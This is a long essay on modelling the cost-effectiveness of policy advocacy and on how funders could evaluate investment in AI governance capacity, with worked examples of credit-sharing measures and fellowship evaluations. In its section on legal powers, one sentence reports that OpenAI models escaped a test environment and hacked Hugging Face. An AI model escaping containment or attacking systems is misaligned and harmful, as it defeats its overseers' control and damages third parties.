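Some models combine both formulas. In 2021 GiveWell recommended about $7 million for a group that helps governments ban the pesticides most often used in suicides. GiveWell's *Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention* puts the group's chance of affecting policy at 60% in Nepal and Sri Lanka, 50% in the Indian state of Maharashtra and 30% in China. It assumes that any ban would come nine years sooner. Multiplying each chance by nine years gives 2.7 expected extra years of a ban in China and 5.4 in Nepal.

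GiveWell started with its general default of ten years for policy change, then subtracted one because governments were already moving towards such rules. Using nine years, it estimated that the group's work was about 50 times as cost-effective as giving cash to people in extreme poverty. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has since raised its total support for the group to over $20 million, which shows continued confidence in the group but doesn't test whether nine years was accurate.

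Founders Pledge's 2018 model of the Clean Air Task Force is more disputed. It estimated that a dollar given to the group would prevent 3.41 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, with a plausible range of 0.182 to 31.4 tonnes. In the comments on *Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund might be more cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities*, a critic objected that much of the benefit came from an assumed 0.5%, 1% or 2% chance that advanced nuclear power would replace coal. The critic thought the true chance was far lower and that the group's nuclear advocacy was as likely as not to increase emissions.

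The possibility of harm matters because even a wide range of estimates is misleading if all of them have the wrong sign. *Climate recommendations in EA* makes a similar objection to the credit that Founders Pledge gave the group for an American tax break for carbon capture, which might keep coal plants running that cheaper wind and solar power would otherwise have replaced.

Johannes Ackva, who manages Founders Pledge's climate fund, says that its grants do not rely on the 2018 calculation. According to *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, he thinks the calculation "radically underestimated the real uncertainty in both directions". The organisation's 2025 model scores policies by multiplying four estimates:

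- importance, the emissions at stake;
- swayability, which is highest when the outcome is a coin toss and equally low at 10% and 90%;
- affectability, how far donors can influence the outcome;
- additionality, how far new money adds to what other funders would have spent.

The software draws each input at random from a range and repeats the calculation 10,000 times. Founders Pledge treats affectability as a relative score, so a value of 1 doesn't mean donors are certain to succeed. The model is therefore better suited to ranking policies than to predicting how many tonnes of emissions a grant will prevent.

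Its concern about repeal soon proved justified. In July 2025, Congress cut back many of the clean-energy tax credits it had passed in 2022, in the same budget bill from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium. One reversal can't confirm odds of 50%, but anyone who assumed the credits would last a decade was badly wrong. *This Moment in Climate Action* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists overestimating support for climate policy among the movement's failures.

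In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models of programmes that draw people into AI safety research. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, which weight a year of research by its likely usefulness. A $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, was estimated to produce 150 extra quality-adjusted research years, at about $35 each. The estimate for a $65,000 competition to detect hidden behaviour in AI models was 26 extra years, at $2,500 each.

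A gap of about 70 times would be a strong reason to hold more parties if the inputs were reliable, but *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which covers courses, student groups and stipends, says that most assumptions were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted. The Center published the code, and a reader who ran it asked where a factor of ten came from. Such checks can find mistakes in the arithmetic, but testing the inputs requires results for a comparison group, which none of the programmes in Thomas-Walters's review had published.

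### Three groups and one law

All these models estimate what one effort added. When several groups worked on the same law, modellers also need a rule for dividing the credit.

In a hypothetical case, a consumer group, a bankers' association and a retailers' association all supported the breach-reporting bill. The consumer group wrote the text, which nobody else could have done, and either association could have delivered enough votes on its own. The bill passed, and the law is worth 800 units.

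Under a simple counterfactual measure, the consumer group's impact is 800 units, because there would be no law without it. The impact of each association is zero, because the other would have delivered the votes without it.

The Shapley value divides all 800 units among the groups. An evaluator imagines the groups joining the campaign one at a time, credits the law to whichever group completes a combination that can pass it, and averages the results over every possible order. Three groups can join in six orders. The consumer group completes the combination in the four orders where at least one association joins before it. Each association completes it in one order, where the consumer group joins first and that association joins second. The shares are therefore four-sixths, one-sixth and one-sixth, or about 533, 133 and 133 units.

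The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility, which measures how close each group came to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on that group. The consumer group was already decisive, so k is 0 and its responsibility is 1. The bankers would have been decisive if the retailers had stayed out, which is one change, so their responsibility is 1/2. The same is true of the retailers. In the 99–1 vote on the AI moratorium, 48 other senators would have had to switch before one vote for the amendment mattered, assuming that a tie would have defeated it. Each of the 99 therefore has a responsibility of 1/49.

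The table gives each measure as a percentage of the law's value and adds two cases with the same groups but different requirements for passing the law.

| Support the law needed | Measure | Consumer group | Bankers | Retailers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer group and either association | Simple counterfactual | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Consumer group and either association | Shapley value | 67% | 17% | 17% | 100% |
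| Consumer group and either association | Degree of responsibility | 100% | 50% | 50% | 200% |
| All three groups | Simple counterfactual | 100% | 100% | 100% | 300% |
| All three groups | Shapley value | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| All three groups | Degree of responsibility | 100% | 100% | 100% | 300% |
| Any one group | Simple counterfactual | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Any one group | Shapley value | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
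| Any one group | Degree of responsibility | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

If all three groups were necessary to pass a law worth 800 units of benefit, a foundation that funds them and adds up their counterfactual claims will count 2,400 units. If any one of them would have been enough, the total is zero. Counting each victory once for a whole pool of groups, as Ranghelli did, avoids the double counting.

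### Which measure to use

A donor deciding whether to give should use the counterfactual, which measures what her money would change given what others are likely to do. Suppose the other two groups have already secured their funding. If all three groups are necessary, paying 300 units to support the third gains a law worth 800, but a donor who relied on the third group's Shapley value of 267 would refuse, and the law would not pass. If any one group is enough, the third group's Shapley value is still 267, so a donor who relied on it would be willing to pay 200 units and would gain nothing.

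Donors can still make mistakes if they each calculate their counterfactual impact separately. Suppose all three groups are necessary to pass a law worth 800 units, and each group costs 300. A donor who expects the others to pay will count the full 800 as the return on spending 300. If three donors all reason this way, they will spend 900 on a law worth 800. Donors who decide at the same time should compare the total cost with the total benefit before anyone commits.

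The original 32 units also depend on what other donors would have done. If there is a 40% chance that someone else would have paid for the whole campaign, the first donor's expected gain through this bill falls to about 19 units. She should then add the value of whatever the other donor does with the money she saved them, which may be large if that donor chooses well.

The Shapley value is usually better for reporting past credit, because the shares add up to exactly one law and a group doesn't lose all its credit just because it had allies. The report should give the counterfactual estimate separately, so that readers don't mistake a fair share of the credit for a prediction of what more money would do. Degree of responsibility has a narrower use, such as showing how close a group or legislator came to deciding the outcome. It is a poor way to divide benefits because the shares can add up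 to more than 100%.

Calculating Shapley values also requires more information than most evaluators have. With three groups, an evaluator must judge whether the bill would have passed under each of eight combinations, and with ten groups there are 1,024. The shares depend on what counts as a group. If all three groups were necessary and the consumer group splits into two organisations that are both necessary, their combined share of the credit is 50%, up from 33% for the single group. Evaluators should therefore fix the list of groups before calculating anything.

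### When the key input is a guess

GiveWell wrote in 2018 that policy advocacy needs a different approach to evidence than its top charities do, partly because so many people influence each policy decision. It still modelled a pesticide grant, to force itself to state its assumptions and weigh them against each other, but warned that the result was less informative than its estimates for those charities.

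LEEP's model can inform a decision even though its figure of eight years is a guess. LEEP estimates that cash transfers cost $746 per DALY averted. A rough calculation from its Malawi inputs suggests that its programme would be more cost-effective than cash transfers even if it brought enforcement forward by only about a month. With Rethink Priorities' lower figure for paint, it would need about three months. A sceptic who doubts the eight years may still accept three months, in which case the exact number hardly matters for this comparison.

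The assumed speed-up matters more when the options are close in cost-effectiveness. If another programme costs $13 per DALY, LEEP looks worse with a speed-up of eight years and better with 12, so the choice depends on a guess. The precision of the $14 and $13 estimates misleads a funder who uses them to rank the two programmes.

Choosing the highest estimate adds a further bias. Suppose ten grants are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be double or half the true value. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one estimate is double, so the top-ranked grant will nearly always look twice as good as it is. This may help explain why GiveWell finds that its estimates tend to fall as it learns more.

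The critic of the Clean Air Task Force model objected to comparing speculative figures with results from randomised trials. Ackva replied that preventing a tonne of emissions directly costs about $100, that advocacy plausibly multiplies the effect of a donation by ten, and that choosing unusually promising policies might multiply it by ten again. This gives about $1 per tonne, within a range he puts at roughly $0.10 to $10. But the two multipliers are also judgements, so the argument makes his estimate easier to understand without adding much evidence for it. If each multiplier could be anywhere from 3 to 30, the cost per tonne would run from about $0.11 to $11, nearly the same range as his.

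Some funders accept this uncertainty because they expect a few large successes to make up for many failures, an approach that Open Philanthropy called hits-based giving. Suppose a foundation makes 20 grants of 2 units each, and each has an independent 5% chance of producing 100 units. The foundation spends 40 units and its expected return is 100, although there is a 36% chance that every grant fails. Requiring strong evidence for each grant could exclude all of them, even though the portfolio's expected return is 2.5 times its cost.

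But a poor portfolio can produce much the same results. If the true chance of success is 1% per grant, the expected gain is only 20 units, half the cost, and the chance that all 20 grants fail is 82%. A funder who initially thought the good and poor portfolios equally likely should still see a 30% chance that hers is the good one after 20 failures, and a 78% chance after at least one success. The arithmetic behind the case for large successes is sound, but the case depends on someone being able to tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance in advance.

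Funders can replace some guesses with data. LEEP's guess of an eight-year wait implies that a country without its help has, on average, about a one-in-eight chance each year of starting to enforce lead limits. Researchers could estimate that chance by recording when similar countries without a LEEP programme acted. If it is one in 20, the average wait is 20 years and LEEP's guess is too cautious. If it is one in four, the average wait falls to four years and the estimated cost in Malawi rises to $21.

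## Assessing investment in AI governance capacity

A cost-effectiveness model requires an outcome to value, such as a government enforcing a legal limit eight years sooner. Much AI policy spending has no single outcome of that kind. It funds AI governance capacity, meaning the people, skills and institutions available to make and carry out AI policy.

Private funders pay for fellowships and research organisations. *I've always been around people who make a living by caring*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the federation's Impact Fellowship has placed over 100 people in the federal government since March 2021. Based on Horizon's salary range, its 35 fellows for 2026 would cost roughly $2.7 million to $6.7 million a year in pay alone. Governments pay for the technical bodies that test AI models and enforce rules on them.

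### Three government bodies

| Body | Staff | Money | Powers over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly 100 or more | £360 million over several years | None; companies give it access voluntarily |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | No official total | $10 million a year | None; companies share their models voluntarily |
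| EU AI Office | More than 140, about 40 of them on AI safety | Budget constraints have hampered enforcement | Can demand documents and access to models, and impose fines |

The British figures come from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, so its total is probably higher. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISSI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, so that budget would be about $80 million, or £60 million. Paying 100 technical staff £145,000 each, the institute's highest salary below its senior leaders, would cost £14.5 million. Much of the budget must therefore go to things a headcount doesn't measure, presumably including computing power.

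CAISSI was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and then, until recently, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, describes its teams as small. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, CAISSI takes guest researchers, so a payroll count would miss some of the people doing its work.

Counts of the EU AI Office's staff are also confusing. The European Commission gives more than 125 on its website. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that a later reply to a member of parliament put the total above 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks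 with a new team*, reported that the EU was adding 38 people. Yet Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a late September count of about 40 in the safety unit. The unit would have had nearly 80 people by then if all 38 had been additional staff for it, so most of them probably already worked there. An evaluator who counted all 38 as new would record a doubling of capacity that may not have happened.

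Even the people who set these budgets are unsure how much capacity to fund. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill authorising $20 million a year for the American AI security centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient". He proposed $100 million instead, then withdrew the proposal. He said it was not yet possible to know exactly how much the centre needed.

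### Why capacity is harder to judge than a campaign

An evaluator can check whether a campaign's bill passed, but a testing institute has no single target and might inform a dozen decisions in a year or none. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the British government how it was strengthening the capacity and resources of its testing institute. The minister's answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), listed international agreements and said other countries had created similar institutes. The answer is some evidence that other governments value the institute, but it doesn't identify a decision the institute changed.

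Capacity is also useful when something unexpected happens. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it withheld from the public because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. The British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. A government that began hiring in April could not have done that. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) likewise argues that federal hiring, which typically takes months, is too slow for security crises, in which days matter.

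If there is a 20% chance each year of an event that puts a team's expertise to serious use, the chance of no such event in three years is 0.8³, or 51%. About half of all three-year evaluations would find no major success, even if every team were excellent. An evaluator can partly make up for this by running exercises in which teams with and without extra specialists respond to the same invented incident. Outside experts then score the responses without knowing who wrote them.

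Expertise is also less useful without legal powers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Uuk's newsletter describes enforcement in this case as murky because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Doubling the AI Office's technical staff would not have given it clearer legal powers to respond.

A funder may also end up strengthening policies she dislikes. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. ABC News later said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think the centre could gain prominence and money. President Trump has called existential risk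 from AI a "hoax". A donor who paid to train some of these officials out of concern about that risk may have helped an administration that rejects her reasons, or may have improved its decisions through them.

AI may change faster than people advance in their careers. After the new British government disbanded the institute's parent department, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months. Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that this equals three generations of frontier models. At that rate, a two-year fellowship spans six generations, and an official who needs ten years to reach a senior post will have seen 30. Knowledge of a particular model will be useless by then, but knowing how to design a test or draft a legal duty should last longer. An evaluator should therefore record which skills a host uses.

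### The American hiring drive

In October 2023, US President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which launched a "National AI Talent Surge" to bring AI specialists into federal agencies. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reported the results through March 2024.

| Route into government | Hired by March 31, 2024 | Planned for April to August 2024 | Planned for September 2024 to September 2025 |
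|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring by agencies | More than 150 | No figure | More than 500 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 21 | 13 | Undecided |
| U.S. Digital Corps | 0 | 52 | Undecided |
| U.S. Digital Service | 1 | 7 | Undecided |

Agencies reported their own hiring figures. These covered "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which could include lawyers, programme managers and recruiters as well as engineers. The figures excluded the Defense Department, which planned to hire thousands.

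Federal News Network later reported that over 200 experts had been hired through several fellowship and technology programmes, but complained that the government still could not clearly define or measure its AI workforce. Angelica Quirarte, an official who recruited for the drive, told Brian Bennett that she had helped hire about 250 in less than a year (*Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). These counts may cover different groups, so neither is a reliable total.

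It is also unclear how many of these people the government would have hired anyway. Applications for AI jobs through the technology programmes rose by an average of 288% in the month after the order, but interest in AI was growing everywhere at the time. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) found that only about a quarter of federal job advertisements asking for AI skills appeared from 2024 onwards, so agencies were already looking for such people before the order. The hiring drive may have brought in more people, better people, or the same people sooner.

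In early 2025 the Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce. Many recent hires were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss. The administration also closed 18F, a digital services office, and the Department of Government Efficiency took over the U.S. Digital Service. Quirarte, who resigned 23 days into the new administration, estimated that about 10% of the 250 people she had helped hire were still in the federal government.

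This is one former official's estimate, and the cuts don't explain every departure. Presidential Innovation Fellows serve for a year, so most of the 21 who had started by March 2024 would have been due to finish around the time of the cuts. But ordinary turnover could hardly remove nine in ten people within about a year. Bennett's article also attributes most of the loss to the new administration, citing several former officials.

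### What the new staff did

According to Bennett, the specialists used AI to look for ways to shorten waits for Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care. The Task Force wrote that new staff had drafted policy on the government's use of AI and were informing work on the electricity grid and on permits. These claims describe useful work, but few name a decision that an outsider could trace to a particular person.

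Most of this work concerned how the government uses AI, and only one of the drive's three stated priorities was regulatory and policy capacity. A funder interested in rules for advanced AI developers would therefore probably overcount by treating all 250 people as AI governance capacity. If a fifth of them worked on such rules, that would be 50 people, of whom perhaps five remained.

The new administration soon wanted similar people. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to focus recruitment on candidates who had designed, deployed and scaled AI systems. A later programme, the US Tech Force, offers technologists two-year posts, according to *Federal Tech Force*, a commentary on the scheme. The programme aims mainly to modernise agencies' systems, so it is a closer replacement for the people who built software than for any who wrote rules for AI companies. Brookings considers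 fixed-term hiring a helpful but insufficient remedy, partly because permanent staff who dislike a change can wait for the technologists to leave.

### Measuring durability

Durability is how much of the capacity a funder paid for still exists after a given time. One way to measure it is in person-years. Suppose a programme places 100 people and normally loses a fifth of those remaining each year. Over five years, it supplies

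100 + 80 + 64 + 51 + 41 = 336 person-years.

If a new government removes 90% of them after the first year, the total falls to 130 person-years. If there is a 30% chance of such a reversal, the expected total is 274. Halving that chance, perhaps by placing people in several levels of government and with both parties, would add about 31 person-years, the same gain as placing 11 more people. Planners of the American drive in 2023 knew that an election was a year away, so the plan needed to account for a possible reversal.

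People are only one of the things that can last.

| What might last | How to measure it | What happened after the American drive |
|---|---|---|
| People | Share still in public work on AI after one, two and three years | About 10% remained in federal government in 2025, by one estimate |
| Posts | Whether the host pays for a similar job after the first person leaves | Agencies sought similar skills again, partly through two-year posts |
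| Rules | Share of the provisions still in force | Many survived in the new administration's guidance |
| Skills | Where those who left now work, and on what | Unknown without tracing the people who left |

In this case, rules lasted longer than staff. President Trump revoked Biden's order, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that memoranda from Trump's budget office kept many of the structures the order had set out or expanded. A specialist who spent six months working on a provision that survived may have had a more lasting impact than one who kept her job.

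However, the survival of these rules is weak evidence that the hiring drive worked. The first Trump administration had already ordered agencies in 2020 to list their uses of AI and set up governance processes. Some of the structures might have survived because they began under the same president, regardless of who worked on them in 2024.

### A three-year evaluation

The American case suggests what a funder should record from the start. Suppose a foundation supports a programme that places 30 people a year in government for one year each, at $150,000 per placement including salary, training and overheads, for a three-year budget of $13.5 million. The programme selects its first group in month 4 and its second in month 16, so an evaluator can record each group's jobs 20 months after selection, in months 24 and 36.

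Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written for the British government, concerns AI tools in public services, but several of its principles apply here. It advises evaluators to start early, describe normal practice before anything changes, specify the comparison group, and write a plan that still works if the programme changes. Evaluators would therefore spend the first three months on a theory of change, with a prediction for each step and a result that would count against that prediction.

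| Step in the theory of change | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows enter AI policy | 55% of fellows and 40% of near-miss applicants work in it 20 months after selection | A gap of less than 5 points |
| Placements add staff | Fewer than half of the offices that wanted a fellow but got none hire someone else | More than three-quarters do |
| Fellows change decisions | One logged decision in four includes an important change that a fellow proposed | Fewer than one in ten do |
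| Capacity lasts | A third of hosts pay for a similar post by month 36 | None do |

These numbers are only illustrations.

Fellows and their supervisors would log each decision they work on, recording the date, the office's plan before the fellow became involved, the fellow's proposal, anyone else who proposed the same thing, and the text the office adopted. Some drafts will be confidential, so hosts could keep them and let the evaluator read them under supervision. At the end, the evaluator would draw 60 entries at random and ask specialists to compare the versions without knowing who wrote which. If they find an important change by the fellow in 15 of the 60, the plausible range for the true share across all entries is about 14% to 36%.

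The evaluator would follow 60 fellows, 60 near-miss applicants, and offices that asked for a fellow and did not get one. The offices are needed because comparing applicants cannot show how often a fellow takes a seat that somebody else would have filled. If 18 of 30 such offices hire somebody else, the plausible range for the share of seats that others would have filled is 42% to 78%. With the other values used earlier for 20 placements, the net gain from 60 placements would be between 11 and 20 full equivalents. Offices that fail to attract a fellow may also struggle to attract anyone else, so when two offices suit a fellow equally well, the programme should toss a coin to decide which one gets the fellow.

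**Traced decisions.** Before each year begins, the evaluator would list upcoming decisions involving a host, pick two or three at random, and write down what evidence she would expect to find if the fellow influenced the decision and if the fellow did not. An evaluator working in June 2026 could have included the choice between $20 million and $100 million for the American centre, then collected the cost estimates and noted who first argued for each figure. In Brussels, she could choose a future round of information requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Drafts of the next round would show who wrote the questions. Random selection stops a programme from submitting only its successes,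 although some of the chosen decisions will come to nothing.

An evaluator the programme can't dismiss should interview hosts before the fellow arrives and again afterwards. The first interview matters more, because the host can still say what it plans to do without a fellow. Hosts have reason to be grateful for free staff, so the evaluator should also speak to colleagues in other offices who dealt with the fellow's work. The programme should make these interviews a written condition of each placement, because even Parliament can find access difficult. The Business and Trade Committee complained that its request to meet the AI Security Institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

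The plan must also cover the possibility that an election closes half the host offices. The evaluator would keep following everyone, record why each person left, and report results separately for the offices that closed. Otherwise, the programme could attribute any disappointing result to the election, or a funder could blame the programme for the election's effects.

### A rule for ending the funding

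With 60 people in each group, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 25 percentage points in policy employment. The predicted gap is only 15 points, so if the grant ends whenever the result is not statistically significant, a programme that meets its target would usually be closed.

A better rule combines two kinds of evidence. The funder could set these two warning signs:

1. The estimated gap in policy employment is below 5 points.
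2. None of three traced decisions shows good evidence that a fellow changed it.

Suppose a good programme has a true gap of 15 points and a 40% chance of leaving such evidence in any one decision, while a useless programme has no gap and a 5% chance of producing misleading evidence. If the two signs are independent, the possible rules perform as follows.

| Funding ends if | Chance of ending a useless programme | Chance of ending a good one by mistake |
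|---|---|---|
| Both signs appear | 61% | 3% |
| Either sign appears | 96% | 32% |

Ending the grant only if both signs appear, and not expanding it if just one does, seems a sensible compromise. A funder should also end support immediately if the programme conceals who pays a fellow or lets a donor direct the fellow's work, even if its other results are good.

### Cost and sensitivity

The evaluation might cost about $1 million. The prices below are rough assumptions.

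| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| One and a half full-time evaluators for three years, at $160,000 a year per post | $720,000 |
| Outside specialists for three traced decisions | $120,000 |
| Finding and paying 120 people to answer two surveys | $36,000 |
| Blind review of drafts | $20,000 |
| Legal advice, secure storage and travel | $104,000 |

The evaluation costs 7% of the programme's $13.5 million budget, but it would cost half the budget of a $2 million programme, so small programmes should share an evaluator. Four programmes of the original size could pool their applicants and detect a gap of 13 points instead of 25.

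Whether the $1 million evaluation is worth funding depends on how likely the programme is to be useless. Suppose a good programme produces benefits worth twice its cost, a useless one produces nothing, and the funder is deciding whether to renew for another $13.5 million. Under the rule that requires both warning signs, the evaluation pays for itself if the funder thinks the programme has more than about a 16% chance of being useless. Given how little evidence such programmes have published, few funders could justify a much lower estimate.

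The study still could not measure the value of being ready for a crisis that did not happen, or the later career of a fellow who ends up running an agency in 2040. Like other comparisons with near-miss applicants, it would also provide little evidence about the programme's strongest fellows.

### Harms to count

Outside money can leave a government dependent on donors. If a foundation pays for five of a committee's six AI specialists, the committee could lose most of its expertise when the foundation changes priorities. A funder can reduce the risk by paying all of the first specialist's salary, half of the second's and none of the third's. This also shows whether the host office values the work enough to pay for it, although poorer offices may drop out.

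Loss of trust is harder to reverse. Critics of Horizon already see its placements as a route to undue influence, and that suspicion may spread to experts with no connection to it. Some people who worry about AI risk suspect that quiet policy work has done more harm than good, partly because the people doing it could not discuss their motives openly. Programmes should publish each fellow's name, host, salary source and donors, along with any subjects the fellow must avoid. Personal interests matter too. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining.

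An evaluator can measure trust by asking legislative staff in both parties, before and after the programme, whether they would accept technical advice from a funded fellow. If she interviewed a different 100 people each time, she would have a good chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share who say yes. She should include offices that have never hosted a fellow, because hosts are the least likely to be suspicious.

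New capacity in one public body can also reduce capacity in another. The British institute recruits from intelligence agencies and universities as well as from companies. Suppose 20 of its 100 staff came from other public bodies, where they were 70% as useful. The public sector would gain the work of 80 + 20 × 0.3, or 86, people. If CAISI's three senior officials move to the White House, a count of experts there will rise by three, but CAISI, an already small testing body, will lose them.

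A failed hiring drive can make later hiring harder. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed a White House AI office under Biden, expects the 2025 cuts to make many specialists hesitate to work in government. If she is right, the next drive will have to pay more or accept weaker candidates, and an assessment of the first drive should count part of that harm against it.

### Should funders wait for proof?

There is a reasonable case for funding capacity without any of this evidence. Governments are making decisions about AI now, and a three-year study would span nine generations of models at Tarassenko's rate. Many governments lack the technical understanding to police AI and rely on companies to regulate themselves. Almost any policy, including a decision to leave the industry alone, requires some capacity. The sums are small compared with what companies spend building AI, so a delay that left a government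 unprepared for a serious incident could do far more harm than a wasted grant.

The case for investment is strongest for a public testing body. A government can't inspect models without qualified staff, and showing this doesn't require a control group. The body's work is also easier to check than a fellow's influence, because outsiders can see whether it tested a new model quickly and whether it found flaws. The New York Times reports that the British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. An evaluator could ask companies which flaws their own teams had already found and which they fixed only after the institute's report.

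But this argument supports having some capacity, and is little help in deciding how much to fund or which providers to choose. It would justify $20 million a year for the American centre as readily as $100 million, and a tenth fellowship as readily as the first. It also gives no reason to prefer a fellowship to a permanent civil service post. Funders have to make these choices, and comparative evidence can inform them.

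An evaluation need not delay the first grant. The foundation can award it immediately, using its best judgement, and use the results only to decide on renewal. But record-keeping has to start early. The Presidential Innovation Fellows and the U.S. Digital Corps received over 2,500 applications for AI-related roles within two weeks of Biden's order, for programmes that expected to hire 114 technologists in 2024. Saving the finalists' scores and asking their permission to follow them would have taken little effort. Researchers could then have compared those who got in with those who narrowly missed, and found out what the hiring drive changed, even after most of its recruits had left.
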